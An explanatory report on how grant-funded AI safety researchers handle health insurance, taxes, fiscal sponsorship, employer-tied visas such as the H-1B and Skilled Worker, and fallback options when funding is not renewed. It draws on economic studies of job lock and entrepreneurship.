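KFF's *What We Know So Far About 2026 ACA Marketplace Enrollment* (2026) reports that sign-ups among people with incomes just above the limit fell by 44% in 2026. This group made up 3% of all sign-ups in 2025 but 27% of the total fall in 2026. Some of those who left will have found cover through a job or a spouse. In a KFF survey early in 2026, 9% of people who had a marketplace plan in 2025, at any income, said they were now uninsured. Others moved to cheaper plans, which helped push the average deductible up by 37%, to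 $3,786.

Premiums will rise again in January. KFF's *What to Expect During 2027 Open Enrollment* puts the average increase at 13%, which would add nearly $1,000 a year to the cost in the example. The income limit will barely change, and *ACA marketplace 2027* (Sprung, 2026) gives it as $63,840 for an individual. A researcher who negotiated a two-year grant in 2025 may therefore be paying for insurance from a budget that assumed much lower premiums.

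### When a grant is not self-employment income

Different tax treatment could change the result by about $10,000. EA Funds' *Can I get tax advice from EV relating to my grant?* says that many countries treat a grant as self-employment income if it is the grantee's main income, but often do not tax a grant that only covers project expenses. The page refers readers to guides for four countries, the newest from August 2021, and suggests including the cost of a tax adviser in the grant application.

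In the United States, a research fellowship can be exempt from income tax, but the IRS's *Topic no. 421, Scholarships, fellowship grants, and other grants* lists studying for a degree among the conditions, so most independent researchers will not qualify. A fellowship can also be subject to income tax but not to self-employment tax. The Wenner-Gren Foundation, which funds research outside AI safety, does not report its grants to the tax authorities, but warns American recipients that they may still owe income tax. According to a guide from Gettysburg College, self-employment tax is due when a fellowship pays someone for work as an independent contractor. If the $90,000 grant were exempt from self-employment tax, it would be equivalent to a salary of about $85,000, but the year would add nothing to the researcher's Social Security record.

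Some countries tax grants more lightly. One LTFF grantee in Brazil told Wagner that a tax lawyer had read the grant agreement and found the money exempt from income tax because the grantee was not providing a service to the funder, which surprised the grantee's accountant. Another commenter reported a similar exemption in Sweden, provided the funder pays the grant as a lump sum. An Australian who was studying independently looked up the rules after reading this and found that the exemption covered only full-time students.

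The timing of a payment can matter as much as its category. Byrnes once received 26 months of pay in a single calendar year. At $90,000 a year, that would be $195,000, enough to push much of the money into a higher tax bracket. Byrnes avoided this by using accrual accounting, which assigns income to the period in which a person earns it.

### Asking for a larger grant

The simplest remedy is to ask for a larger grant. To match the $90,000 job above, a grant would have to be about $104,000 to $109,000, which is 16% to 21% more than the salary. Ben Williamson, who had received three grants from another fund at EA Funds and paid tax in Britain as self-employed, thought its managers would probably be happy to add 10% to 20% to a salary in some circumstances. That is close to the increase needed in the American example, and it would still cost the funder less than employing someone.

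However, a grantee has to know about these costs before applying. LTFF commonly paid 30% less than industry, so a researcher who could earn $128,600 in industry would have received $90,000. That grant would have been equivalent to a salary of $73,000 to $76,000, a cut of more than 40% before counting any shares or bonus from the industry job.

A grant must also cover the months between grants. In *I'm leaving AI alignment*, rmoehn (2020) describes living in southern Japan on $5,000 a month, which had to pay for social insurance, time spent on accounts and a reserve for periods without funding. The funding lasted nine of roughly thirteen months, so it averaged about $3,500 a month over the whole period.

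### Becoming a host's employee

A researcher can also get an employer by joining a fiscal sponsor. Under Model A sponsorship, the project legally becomes part of the sponsor, which can put the researcher on its payroll. Private foundations often prefer to pay a charity, because a foundation that makes grants to individuals for study or similar purposes incurs a tax unless the IRS has approved its selection procedure in advance.

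Ashgro specializes in AI safety and is now run by JJ Hepburn, formerly of AI Safety Support. Its *FAQs* gives an independent technical researcher with a grant as an example of a typical client. The project lead becomes an Ashgro employee, and the fee is usually 5% to 10% of the project's revenue, at the lower end of the 5% to 15% that Northeastern University School of Law (2025) gives as typical for fiscal sponsors. Ashgro can work with projects in most countries. Its *Operations Associate* advert, open in June 2026, listed accounting, grant management, expenses and human resources among Ashgro's services.

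Joining a payroll does not guarantee good benefits. A copy of one of Ashgro's tax filings on the data site Siviq shows $1,255 in pension contributions and $14,254 in other employee benefits, together about 0.6% of its $2.67 million in total spending. Some of the total will have gone to contractors, prizes and equipment, but $14,254 would cover fewer than two people on a $7,500 health plan. Anyone considering a host for its insurance has good reason to ask what the plan is and whose budget pays for it.

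The project's own budget usually pays for benefits. *Hiring & Employment*, from the general American sponsor NOPI, says that the project covers all employment costs and that employees must live in the United States and have the right to work there. Projects also fund a retirement contribution of 3% of pay. According to NOPI's *Employer of Record*, most benefits require an average of 20 hours of work a week and start on the first of the month after 30 days of employment.

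After the host's fee of 5% to 10%, a $7,500 health plan, the employer's payroll taxes and a 3% retirement contribution, the $90,000 grant would support a salary of about $66,000 to $70,000, or slightly less where the host pays unemployment insurance. The self-employed researcher was left with $73,000 to $76,000, so hosting costs several thousand dollars a year. In return, a hosted researcher does less paperwork, can receive money from more funders, and may be able to claim unemployment benefits when the grant ends.

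Hosts also limit whom they take and set their own terms. In *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, Convergence Analysis offers to host outside AI safety teams for about 7% of what they spend and promises an answer within two weeks of a first call. But teams must spend at least $100,000 a year, which excludes someone whose only income is a $90,000 grant.

Social Good Fund, another general sponsor, gives no benefits to temporary staff or to anyone working under 25 hours a week, and it requires each project to always keep three months of salary and benefits in its account. A researcher with a one-year grant would reach that minimum after nine months. The sponsor also warns that a project that cannot meet payroll must lay off its employees before the next payroll. Employment through a host therefore adds protections but does not make the income last longer.

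Researchers also give up some control. Superbloom (2026), which sponsors design and technology projects, owns the intellectual property created under Model A unless the parties agree otherwise in writing. Sponsors have reason to be careful because they carry the legal liability. Raft Foundation, another sponsor, calls employing people by far the riskiest thing sponsors do, because wrongful dismissal claims and similar disputes make up a large share of lawsuits against nonprofits.

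Shared offices such as the London Initiative for Safe AI and FAR.Labs in Berkeley give researchers a desk and colleagues, which someone working alone at home may miss more than a pension. Having a desk there does not make researchers employees, so they still have to arrange their own insurance and savings.

### Do people stay in jobs to keep their insurance?

Some people who would like to leave a job for a grant may stay because they would lose their benefits. Economists call this "job lock" and have studied it since the early 1990s. Their evidence comes from American workers in general, few of whom resemble AI safety researchers.

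The best-known estimate of job lock, in which workers stay in a job to keep their health insurance, is from Brigitte Madrian's 1994 study, which used a 1987 national survey of medical spending. A new insurer could then refuse to cover an existing illness, so people with high medical costs had more to lose by changing jobs. Because sick people may also change jobs less often for other reasons, Madrian measured the gap in turnover between workers with high and low expected medical costs, and compared that gap among workers who had insurance from their employer with the gap among those who didn't. The results implied that job lock cut voluntary departures among insured workers by a quarter, from 16% to 12% a year.

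Kanika Kapur used the same survey in 1998 and reproduced Madrian's result. After changing the comparison groups and using better data on family health, Kapur found a small, statistically insignificant effect, with estimates precise enough to rule out a large one. Madrian's estimate, the best known in this literature, therefore depends heavily on which workers are compared.

Changes in the law are a better test, because workers do not choose them. In another 1994 study, Jonathan Gruber and Madrian looked at state and federal rules that let people keep an employer's plan for a time after leaving, at their own expense. The right to one year of continued cover raised job changes by about 10%.

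Fairlie, Kapur and Gates came closest to studying the choice between a salary and a grant. Their 2011 study compared American men just before and just after their 65th birthday, when they qualify for Medicare, the public insurance for older people. Business ownership rose from roughly 25% to 28% within months, with no similar jump at other ages from 55 to 75. This is good evidence that the need for health insurance through an employer keeps some people out of self-employment, though most AI safety researchers tend to be much younger and healthier than these men.

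Studies disagree on whether public insurance reduces employment. Craig Garthwaite, Tal Gross and Matthew Notowidigdo found that after Tennessee removed about 170,000 adults from its public plan in 2005, many of them took jobs, particularly jobs with health cover. Oregon held a lottery for public insurance in 2008, which allowed a randomized comparison, and Katherine Baicker, Amy Finkelstein and colleagues found no significant effect on employment. Both programmes served people with low incomes, for whom insurance costs a far larger share of earnings than it does for people with higher incomes.

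Since 2014 insurers have had to accept applicants with existing illnesses at the same price as everyone else, so the mechanism Madrian studied no longer applies. The cost of a plan can still deter people from leaving a job, especially older workers and parents. An engineer leaving a company with 20 or more staff can usually keep its health plan for up to 18 months by paying the full premium plus 2%. That would be about $1,390 a month for one person and $4,160 for a family at the Californian foundation's rates. A year of family coverage would take more than half of a $90,000 grant.

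## Visas that depend on an employer

When funding stops, a researcher working abroad can lose the right to stay in the country as well as pay and insurance. Most work visas depend on a sponsoring employer, whose petition or licence supports the visa, and the right to stay may end soon after the job does. When a small nonprofit fails to win a grant renewal, its foreign staff have to look for new jobs under a legal deadline.

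### Why an individual grant rarely supports a visa

Governments mostly give work visas for particular jobs. In the United States, an employer files a petition that describes the job and commits to a wage. In Britain, a licensed employer issues a certificate for the job and reports to the government if the worker leaves. A funder that gives a researcher $80,000 for a year's work does none of this, so the researcher may have enough money to live on but no job to base a visa on.

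Some researchers can work on a grant without a visa tied to an employer. Recent graduates of American universities can sometimes live on a grant for a year, and a university can host a visiting scholar who is funded from elsewhere. Britain has a visa for accomplished researchers that doesn't require an employer. Permanent residents can take a grant as freely as citizens.

### Working on a student visa

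Many foreign researchers start their American careers on Optional Practical Training (OPT), which lets them work for 12 months in the field of their degree. Graduates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) can apply for another 24 months. The Department of Homeland Security's *Improving and Expanding Training Opportunities for F-1 Nonimmigrant Students With STEM Degrees* (2016) limits unemployment to 90 days during the first 12 months and 150 days in total for those who get the extension. BYU-Idaho tells its graduates to count weekends and holidays, any week with less than 20 hours of work, and days spent abroad while unemployed toward these limits.

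An individual grant can meet the work requirement in the first year, because self-employment in the right field counts as employment. Waiting for a grant is riskier, because the average wait for a decision from Lightcone Commons is about three and a half months, longer than the 90 days of unemployment allowed. Unpaid work of at least 20 hours a week can stop the count of unemployed days where labour law allows such work, but the graduate then needs savings.

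The STEM extension requires an employer that uses E-Verify, a government system for checking the right to work. The employer must also write a training plan with the graduate and attest that it has the staff and resources to carry it out. Adelphi University adds that the employer must supervise the graduate directly and that a third party cannot pay the salary. A graduate who spends the first year on a grant therefore has to find a job for the second. A fellowship may not qualify if one organization pays the stipend and a mentor elsewhere supervises the research.

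Optional Practical Training (OPT) could become much more expensive. In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026) proposed charging $70,000 for a first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. Alonso (2026), in *Trump Proposes $70K Fee for Foreign Student Work Program*, reports that the government expects educational institutions to pay. The fees for a STEM graduate who used both periods would total $100,000, the figure in the title of a think tank's critique, Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026). Public comments closed on November 9, according to NoticeWatch's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), and the proposal gives no effective date. If universities passed the cost on to employers, a frontier lab could pay it far more easily than a nonprofit with five staff.

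### The H-1B lottery and who can skip it

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled professional jobs and normally lasts up to six years. The government issues 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced degrees, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Court Rejects Trump's Bid to Revive $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee* (2026). Far more people want one, so the government holds a lottery each spring for jobs that start in October.

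The 2026 lottery was the first to favour better-paid jobs. The government sorts wages into four levels for each occupation and area, and a job gets one entry at the lowest level and four at the highest. When the Department of Homeland Security proposed the change, it estimated the chance of selection at about 15% for the lowest level and 61% for the highest. A nonprofit that pays less than nearby companies would therefore usually have worse odds.

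Many nonprofits do not have to enter the H-1B lottery. Universities, nonprofits affiliated with them, government research organizations and nonprofit research organizations are exempt from the annual limit and can file a petition at any time of year. To qualify as a nonprofit research organization, an employer must be tax-exempt and do research as a fundamental activity. Before January 2025, research had to be its main activity, which excluded more groups. An institute that publishes alignment research has a good claim to the exemption. A charity that mostly runs training courses or campaigns for legislation has a weaker one, and a for-profit safety startup has none.

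The exemption belongs to the employer, so a worker who moves to a company can't keep it. Someone who has only held an exempt H-1B must normally go through the lottery before joining a frontier lab on an H-1B. A researcher at an exempt nonprofit can move to a university within weeks, but might wait most of a year to start at Anthropic.

### The $100,000 payment

In September 2025 President Trump ordered employers to pay $100,000 for new H-1B visas. According to Pavithran, in *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*, the order generally exempted people already in the country on student visas and did not apply to standard renewals. It had no general exception for nonprofits, so a research organization hiring from abroad would have had to pay more than many of its researchers earn in a year.

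Courts have disagreed about whether the payment is legal:

- In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it, as Mekelburg (2025), in *Trump's $100,000 H-1B visa application fee upheld by judge*, reports.
- On June 8, 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin in Massachusetts struck it down in a case brought by 20 states, as told in CBS News' *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*. Sorokin ruled that it amounted to an unlawful tax.
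- A temporary pause then let the government go on charging the fee, according to the University of Michigan International Center's *$100,000 H-1B Fee Invalidated* (2026).
- On July 24 an appeals court in Boston refused to suspend Sorokin's ruling any longer, as Raymond (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*, reports.

The Department of Homeland Security said it would not collect the money while the ruling stands, according to Adams and Reese's *Yet Another $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee Update* (2026). Trump nonetheless extended the order in September, and Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) gives its new end date as September 2027. The Massachusetts ruling stops the government from enforcing the order, but that could change, since both rulings are on appeal and the National Law Review lists a third case in California.

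A separate proposal, the Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), published in August, would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts towards the annual limit. Research nonprofits exempt from that limit would not pay the fee. For-profit startups would pay it in full, as would a lab hiring a researcher away from an exempt nonprofit. The fee would make exempt nonprofits more attractive to foreign researchers at first but harder to leave later.

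### The O-1 and the J-1

The O-1 visa is for people of "extraordinary ability" and has no annual limit or lottery. Applicants without a major international award must usually meet at least three of eight criteria, such as publishing scholarly articles, judging other people's work, making original contributions of major significance or earning a high salary. A well-cited researcher may qualify fairly easily, but someone who graduated a year ago and has one workshop paper probably will not.

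An employer or agent must file the O-1 petition, and the first approval lasts up to three years. In January 2025 the immigration service confirmed that a company owned by the applicant can file. A researcher could in principle use such a company to receive grant money and sponsor their own visa, but would need a lawyer, a credible plan of work and a funder willing to pay a company instead of a person.

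The sponsor of a J-1 exchange visa does not have to fund the visitor. The sponsor is a university or other organization approved by the State Department, and a foundation can pay the living costs. For a researcher with an individual grant and a willing professor, this may be the most practical way to live in the United States. The work has to stay within the exchange programme, and visitors normally have 30 days to leave after finishing it. Even after a one-year stay, some must also spend two years in their home country, or get a waiver, before they can move to an H-1B or permanent residence.

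### Sixty days to find another sponsor

People who lose an H-1B or O-1 job currently have up to 60 days to leave the US, change status or find a new sponsor. Shen (2026) describes the limits in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. People cannot work during this period, and it ends early if their visa approval expires first. They can use it only once per approval, and the government can shorten it in individual cases.

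If a new employer files a petition within the 60 days, an H-1B holder may start work as soon as the immigration service receives it. An O-1 holder has to wait for approval, but for about $3,000 extra, the service promises to act on the petition within 15 working days.

In September 2026 the Department of Homeland Security proposed abolishing the 60-day grace period. According to the official summary in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026), this would restore a direct link between a worker's status and their job. *Trump Administration Proposes Cutting Grace Period for H-1B and Other Visas* (de Guzman, 2026) says some workers would become deportable as soon as they lost their jobs.

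The department argues that abolishing the grace period would save work, because it may have had to check the period in more than 1.9 million filings since fiscal year 2018. Shen objects that the department has not shown how many of those filings needed more than a quick look. Workers would also rush to apply for visitor status, and a new employer's petition would then have to wait for that application to succeed. The Chamber has an interest in keeping the rule because it represents companies that hire foreign workers, but its claim that two filings would replace one is specific and easy to check. Comments closed on November 10, and the existing rule applies until the department issues a final one.

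### Skilled Worker and Global Talent in Britain

Britain's Skilled Worker visa resembles the H-1B but has no lottery. The employer needs a sponsor licence, the job must be skilled enough, and the salary must meet a minimum, which the government raised to £41,700 for most new applicants in July 2025. A small charity can get a licence, but it must show that it is a genuine employer and take on reporting duties.

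If the job ends, the employer has ten working days to tell the Home Office, which then writes to the worker and usually cuts the visa to 60 days from the date of its decision. The worker therefore often has longer than in the United States, but can't know in advance how much longer. Moving to a new sponsor requires a new application, and the worker normally has to wait for approval before starting the new job.

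The Global Talent visa lasts up to five years and does not depend on an employer. Its holders can take a job, leave it, live on an individual grant or start an organization without asking the Home Office. They keep their right to stay if they lose funding, but they need to show earnings in their field when they apply to extend the visa or settle.

Most applicants for the UK's Global Talent visa need an endorsement as a leader or potential leader from an approved body, such as the Royal Society for scientists. Academic applicants have quicker routes if they hold certain university posts, fellowships or large grants from approved funders. Applicants qualify largely through success in conventional institutions, which independent researchers who publish mainly on internet forums may lack. Early-career researchers may therefore need to spend a few years on a Skilled Worker visa first.

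### A five-person nonprofit loses its grant

A hypothetical researcher holds an H-1B at a five-person alignment nonprofit in Berkeley. The nonprofit is exempt from the lottery, and this is the researcher's first H-1B. On Friday, December 18, 2026, the director tells the staff that their main funder has refused to renew its grant and that salaries will stop on January 29. The researcher has six weeks of paid notice and then a 60-day grace period, a total of 102 days ending on March 30, 2027. Preparing a new petition takes perhaps three weeks, so the researcher needs an offer by about March 9, 81 days after the announcement.

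A colleague in an identical post is an American citizen. The table compares what each can do.

| | Citizen | Researcher on an exempt H-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline to stay in the country | None | March 30, 2027 |
| Individual grant or freelance work | Can start at once | Not allowed on this visa |
| Job at a university or exempt nonprofit | Can start at once | Can start once the new employer files |
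| Job at a frontier lab | Can start at once | Needs the lottery and an October start, or an O-1 |
| Unemployment benefits | Usually | Generally not, without permission to work |

The researcher's most realistic option is another exempt employer. University hiring can take months, though a professor who already has funding may hire faster. The other small nonprofits nearby may depend on the same funder. A frontier lab could enter the researcher in the March 2027 lottery, but even if selected, the researcher could not start work until October 1, six months after the deadline. An O-1 could allow an earlier start if the researcher's record is strong enough and a lawyer can assemble the evidence in time.

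The researcher could apply for visitor status before March 30 and remain while the government considers the application, but without permission to work. They could also go home, where a funder may be able to support the same research through an individual grant. If the nonprofit dismisses an H-1B worker before the approved period ends, it must offer to pay reasonable travel costs. The amount is small, but it comes due when the nonprofit has the least money. A host organization could employ the researcher on a grant, but only if it is willing to sponsor a visa.

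The value of early notice can be estimated. Suppose that finding a job takes four months on average, as in the earlier examples, and that the chance of an offer is the same every day. The probability of an offer within *t* days is then 1 − e^(−*t*/120), where e is about 2.718. Allowing three weeks for paperwork gives these chances of finding a new sponsor in time:

| Notice before the last working day | With the 60 days | If the government abolishes them |
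|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 0% |
| Six weeks | 49% | 16% |
| Three months | 66% | 44% |

The true chances are probably lower, because four months is a guess for someone who can take any job, and the researcher has far fewer to choose from. The citizen would also have about an even chance of still being without an offer on March 9, but could keep looking and take temporary work to pay the rent. The director controls how much notice staff get, which is one of the most important numbers in the table. Telling them about the funding risk three months before the money runs out, instead of six weeks, raises the researcher's chance from 49% to 66% and has little downside for the nonprofit, except that some staff might leave early.

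In London, the same researcher on a Skilled Worker visa would have 60 days from the date the Home Office's cancellation took effect. If the visa were cancelled from March 1, the deadline would be April 30. A frontier lab with a licence could sponsor the researcher straight away, since Britain has no visa lottery. On a Global Talent visa, the researcher would have no deadline until the visa expired, and would be in a position close to the citizen's.

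### Do visa rules steer people to large employers?

The best evidence comes from American science and engineering in general. In a 2019 study, Michael Roach and John Skrentny followed 2,324 people with STEM doctorates from 39 leading American universities into their first jobs in industry. The foreign graduates had applied to technology startups and received offers at about the same rate as the Americans, but were about half as likely to work at one. Roach and Skrentny attributed part of the difference to visas, since a large company has lawyers, has sponsored many people before and is unlikely to close before the paperwork is done.

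Roach, Skrentny and Henry Sauermann surveyed about 5,600 doctoral students and found that the foreign students were more tolerant of risk than the Americans and more interested in founding or joining a startup, but less likely to do either after graduating. Differences in ambition are therefore a poor explanation for the gap. Foreign graduates may still have turned startups down for reasons other than their visas, such as having no family nearby to help them if the company failed, and neither study assigned visas at random.

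Unlike these startups, an AI safety nonprofit can skip the lottery, and that exemption seems to affect where people work. Catalina Amuedo-Dorantes and Delia Furtado compared former international students who needed an H-1B with those from countries such as Canada and Australia, whose citizens had other visas available. They found that the H-1B limit, which began to bind in 2004, made the first group more likely to work at academic institutions, even outside their field of study. Visa rules can therefore push people away from companies as well as towards them. Small for-profit employers lose the most, because they have to compete in the lottery without a large firm's money or experience.

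Workers whose visas tie them to an employer still change jobs. Jennifer Hunt and Bin Xie used a national survey of American graduates and found that holders of temporary work visas changed jobs voluntarily about as often as similar natives. Their moves jumped when they received permanent residence, which suggests that many had been waiting for it. Briggs Depew, Peter Norlander and Todd Sørensen found that foreign staff at six large Indian technology firms moved between employers considerably, though less during the recession. Most of the people in these studies worked in much larger job markets than AI safety, with many more employers able to sponsor them. Being free to change sponsors helps a researcher less if only ten employers hire in their speciality and several of those rely on the same funder.

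AI safety workers have published very few accounts of choosing or losing a job because of a visa, so how often this happens is unknown. Adverts show only what employers offer. Two short programmes differ: the MATS Residency includes visa support, and Anthropic's Conceptual Reasoning fellowship does not. In its standard advert for permanent jobs, Anthropic promises reasonable efforts to get a visa for anyone who receives an offer, and says it retains a lawyer to help. A year's grant may come with no visa, which gives a foreign researcher a reason to choose the lab apart from its pay or research.

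## What people can fall back on when funding ends

How much a worker loses when a funder declines to renew their grant depends largely on their fallback option, meaning the best other position they could take.

### Two researchers with the same odds

Suppose two researchers, Ruth and Daniel, each live on a one-year grant of $90,000 and have a 30% chance of being refused a second year. Ruth has savings and an open offer from a software firm at the same pay, and could start within a month. Daniel has neither, and would need six months to find work that pays $60,000 a year. The table shows what each would lose in the year after a refusal.

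| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Months without pay | 1 | 6 |
| Pay lost during the gap | $7,500 | $45,000 |
| Lower pay for the rest of the year | None | $15,000 |
| Total loss after a refusal | $7,500 | $60,000 |
| Expected loss (30% of the total) | $2,250 | $18,000 |

Daniel's expected loss is eight times Ruth's. To bring it down to hers by changing only his chance of refusal, the funder would have to cut that chance from 30% to under 4%.

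Most of the difference comes from Ruth's offer, which shortens the gap. Her savings pay the rent in the meantime and would let her turn down a bad job, though they don't reduce the loss. Ruth might end up with more money, since grants often pay less than industry, and her main loss would then be the research.

Suppose both could switch to a more ambitious project that raises the chance of refusal from 30% to 45%. Switching would cost Ruth $1,125 in expected income and Daniel $9,000. If each would give up $5,000 a year to do the ambitious project, Ruth should switch and Daniel should not.

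Daniel has a further reason for caution, because a large loss hurts more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. Economists often model this by assuming that halving someone's income hurts equally at any income level. Under that assumption, a 70% chance of $90,000 and a 30% chance of $30,000 is worth as much to Daniel as a guaranteed income of:

90,000^0.7 × 30,000^0.3 ≈ $64,700

Daniel would give up about $25,300 a year for a guaranteed renewal, well above his expected loss of $18,000. Ruth would give up only about $2,300, even without counting her savings.

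### What makes a fallback weak

People's job options outside the field can get worse while their grant is still running. One independent alignment researcher with a year or two of funding wrote that newcomers need at least a year of study before they can do useful work, and that two years away can leave them with almost no chance of returning to their old career. The second claim is probably too pessimistic for an engineer who spends those years building tests for AI models, since many companies want people who can do that. It is more plausible for someone working on abstract theories of agency, which few employers outside the field would pay for.

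Specialists can judge a researcher's forum posts, but a university hiring committee will look for papers and a software firm will look for working code. Independent researchers may also have no manager to give them a reference, and the grantmaker who funded them may have read only an application and a final report. Those without a relevant degree have little else to show an employer who doesn't know them.

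Family obligations make a gap in funding more expensive and limit which jobs a person can take next. A parent whose household costs $6,000 a month would need $36,000 to cover a six-month gap like Daniel's, and might not be able to move to San Francisco or London for the next job.

McAleese counted fewer than 120 organizations in AI safety, so few are hiring at any one time. One organization reported 670 applications for a single post. Hiring can also be slow. In interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field, one described an eight-stage, eight-month process for a job managing a small team. Most of these professionals came forward after reading an article about problems with hiring in the field, so they are probably not typical. If Daniel's search took eight months instead of six, his loss after a refusal would rise from $60,000 to $70,000.

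### Engineers and policy specialists

An engineer who leaves AI safety can apply to any company that writes software. A policy specialist has fewer places to go, mainly think tanks, government, law and lobbying firms, and companies with policy teams. Detailed knowledge of how a state legislature might regulate frontier AI, for example, is valuable only to employers who care about that legislation.

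Some of those employers have been hiring. OpenAI was expanding its policy team in September 2026 as efforts to regulate AI intensified across the United States, according to *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026). Enough former Biden officials have moved to the industry that a watchdog group follows them in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026). Anthropic had also appointed at least two former Trump officials in 2026, and OpenAI at least three, according to *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (东方财富网, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site.

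These hires are weak evidence about the prospects of a junior analyst at a nonprofit, because the companies may be paying for contacts and government experience that the analyst lacks. Some specialists would also refuse to work for a company they had hoped to regulate.

Government jobs depend partly on who governs. *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain* (Frazier, 2025) reports that the Biden administration had hired 250 AI practitioners by October 2024. In February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that all probationary employees at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) expected to be fired imminently. Frazier put the number of planned dismissals at 497. NIST housed the US AI Safety Institute, which was so new that most of its staff were still on probation, a period that typically lasts a year, according to Fortune (2025). Probationary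 employees lack the protection against dismissal that longer-serving civil servants have.

The cuts that followed in March were much smaller. NIST fired 73 probationary employees, 42 of whom worked in the offices that run a semiconductor programme (Axios, 2025). It is unclear how many of the other 31 worked on AI, so the early reports that the institute had been gutted do not reliably show how many people lost their jobs. NIST fired no technical staff in that round, although they could have found plenty of demand for their skills in the private sector.

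The institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later in 2025, and its leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April the government chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but Burns was gone within days. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes the removal to Burns's ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) says only that the Commerce Department picked Chris Fall instead while Burns was still completing the hiring process. Fall resigned a few months later, and MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that the head of NIST would take over temporarily. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) says that in November the centre still had no permanent director and had lost other staff, but does not say how many left or why.

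If Burns lost the post over ties to Anthropic, experience that most technology companies would value was a disadvantage in government. Burns could presumably return to technical research, but a career policy specialist removed for similar reasons might have to wait for the next administration or find an employer aligned with the opposition. These reports mix dismissals with resignations and don't give a total for AI policy staff, but they show that a change of government can end someone's job and also rule out some of the jobs they would have fallen back on.

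Former officials can't count on finding work at AI safety nonprofits either. One public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, reported hearing from several people in AI safety that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for the field.

### Advice about leaving a job

In 2024 Habryka advised people not to quit a job if Coefficient Giving had promised them only one year of funding. Habryka argued that a career change usually takes longer than a year and that a second grant might depend on fitting the funder's political priorities or protecting its reputation. Habryka suggested that anyone planning a large change try to negotiate two or three years of funding, or find another funder to cover a further year or two. Habryka would also largely discount informal promises of future grants or of an "exit grant" to cover the end of the work.

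Mathieu Putz, who worked on the funder's career transition grants, thought short grants were reasonable, particularly because grantees know the length when they accept. Habryka agreed that much of this funding could reasonably be short, but thought people should avoid giving up much of their standing in another career in the hope of later grants.

Habryka was not a neutral adviser, since Lightcone could no longer get money from Coefficient Giving, and the comments about the funder's motives were partly speculation. But the point about timing doesn't depend on those motives. If a career change takes 18 months and the grant lasts 12, someone has to pay for the other six. More funders are active in 2026 than when Habryka wrote, so the chance of another grant may be better, but a refusal would hurt someone like Daniel as much as before.

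A 2026 proposal for recruiting more mid-career people makes a similar argument. It says that the field's fellowships suit beginners, and that it is unreasonable to ask someone established to quit, take a large pay cut and join a three-month programme with no stable job at the end. It suggests inviting people with strong records to a short workshop, then offering them a transition grant and help finding co-founders.

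Taking a fellowship doesn't always mean a large pay cut. Anthropic's weekly stipend of $3,850 comes to about $50,000 over thirteen weeks, slightly more than a $180,000 job pays in the same time. The uncertainty about what comes after the fellowship is harder to fix. A recent graduate who can't find a post afterward is roughly back where they started, but a 45-year-old hospital administrator may have given up seniority and a pension, and their old job may no longer exist.

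One commenter replied that a difficult entry might be useful because it selects people who are really committed, but conceded that family obligations would stop some people however committed they were. The main weakness of using hardship as a filter is that it can't distinguish people who don't care enough from people who have a mortgage and no savings.

At least three of the mid-career professionals interviewed took the risk of leaving stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Because the interviews covered people already trying to enter the field, they can't show how many others decided against it.

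### When people have a guaranteed way back

Studies of entrepreneurs provide stronger evidence that fallback options affect decisions, because legal changes gave some people a better fallback than others regardless of their ambition. Neither of the two studies below involved AI safety workers.

At the end of 2000, most Canadian provinces extended how long employers had to hold a new mother's job open, from about 30 weeks on average to 52. Only mothers who gave birth on or after December 31 qualified. In *Does Career Risk Deter Potential Entrepreneurs?*, Gottlieb, Townsend and Xu (2016) used the 2006 census to compare mothers who gave birth before and after that date, and used fathers, whose leave-taking barely changed, to account for other changes around the new year.

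About five years later, the mothers with longer leave were 1.9 percentage points more likely to earn most of their income from self-employment. Only 4.2% of mothers in the sample did so, which makes this an increase of about 45%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 80%. The effect was strongest among women from industries where people who try self-employment and come back lose a lot in wages, as one would expect if fear of returning to lower wages had been holding them back.

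The reform also extended partial income support from 25 weeks to 50, so the extra money might explain the result. Quebec already protected mothers' jobs for 70 weeks and gained only the longer income support, and Gottlieb and colleagues found no significant effect there. More income support alone therefore seems not to have been enough. No province extended only job protection, so it is unknown whether that would have worked without the extra money.

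Before a reform that took effect in 2001 and became widely known in 2002, people in France lost their unemployment benefits as soon as they started a business. The reform let them keep their claim to the remaining benefits for up to three years, so they could fall back on these if the business failed. The benefits also topped up a low business income, but fell by one euro for every euro the business earned.

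The reform helped only people who were unsure whether they would earn more from a business than from their benefits. Hombert, Schoar and colleagues (2020), in *Can Unemployment Insurance Spur Entrepreneurial Activity?*, compared industries by how often founders work alone, as unemployed founders often do. The number of new firms grew 14 percentage points more in the quarter of industries where solo founders are most common than in the quarter where they are least common.

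Hombert and colleagues found no sign that a safety net attracts weaker people, which a funder might worry about. The new firms failed no more often than earlier ones and grew about as fast, and their founders were as well educated. However, survival and growth measure the quality of a business, and the study could not measure judgement and motives, which a funder of AI safety research also cares about.

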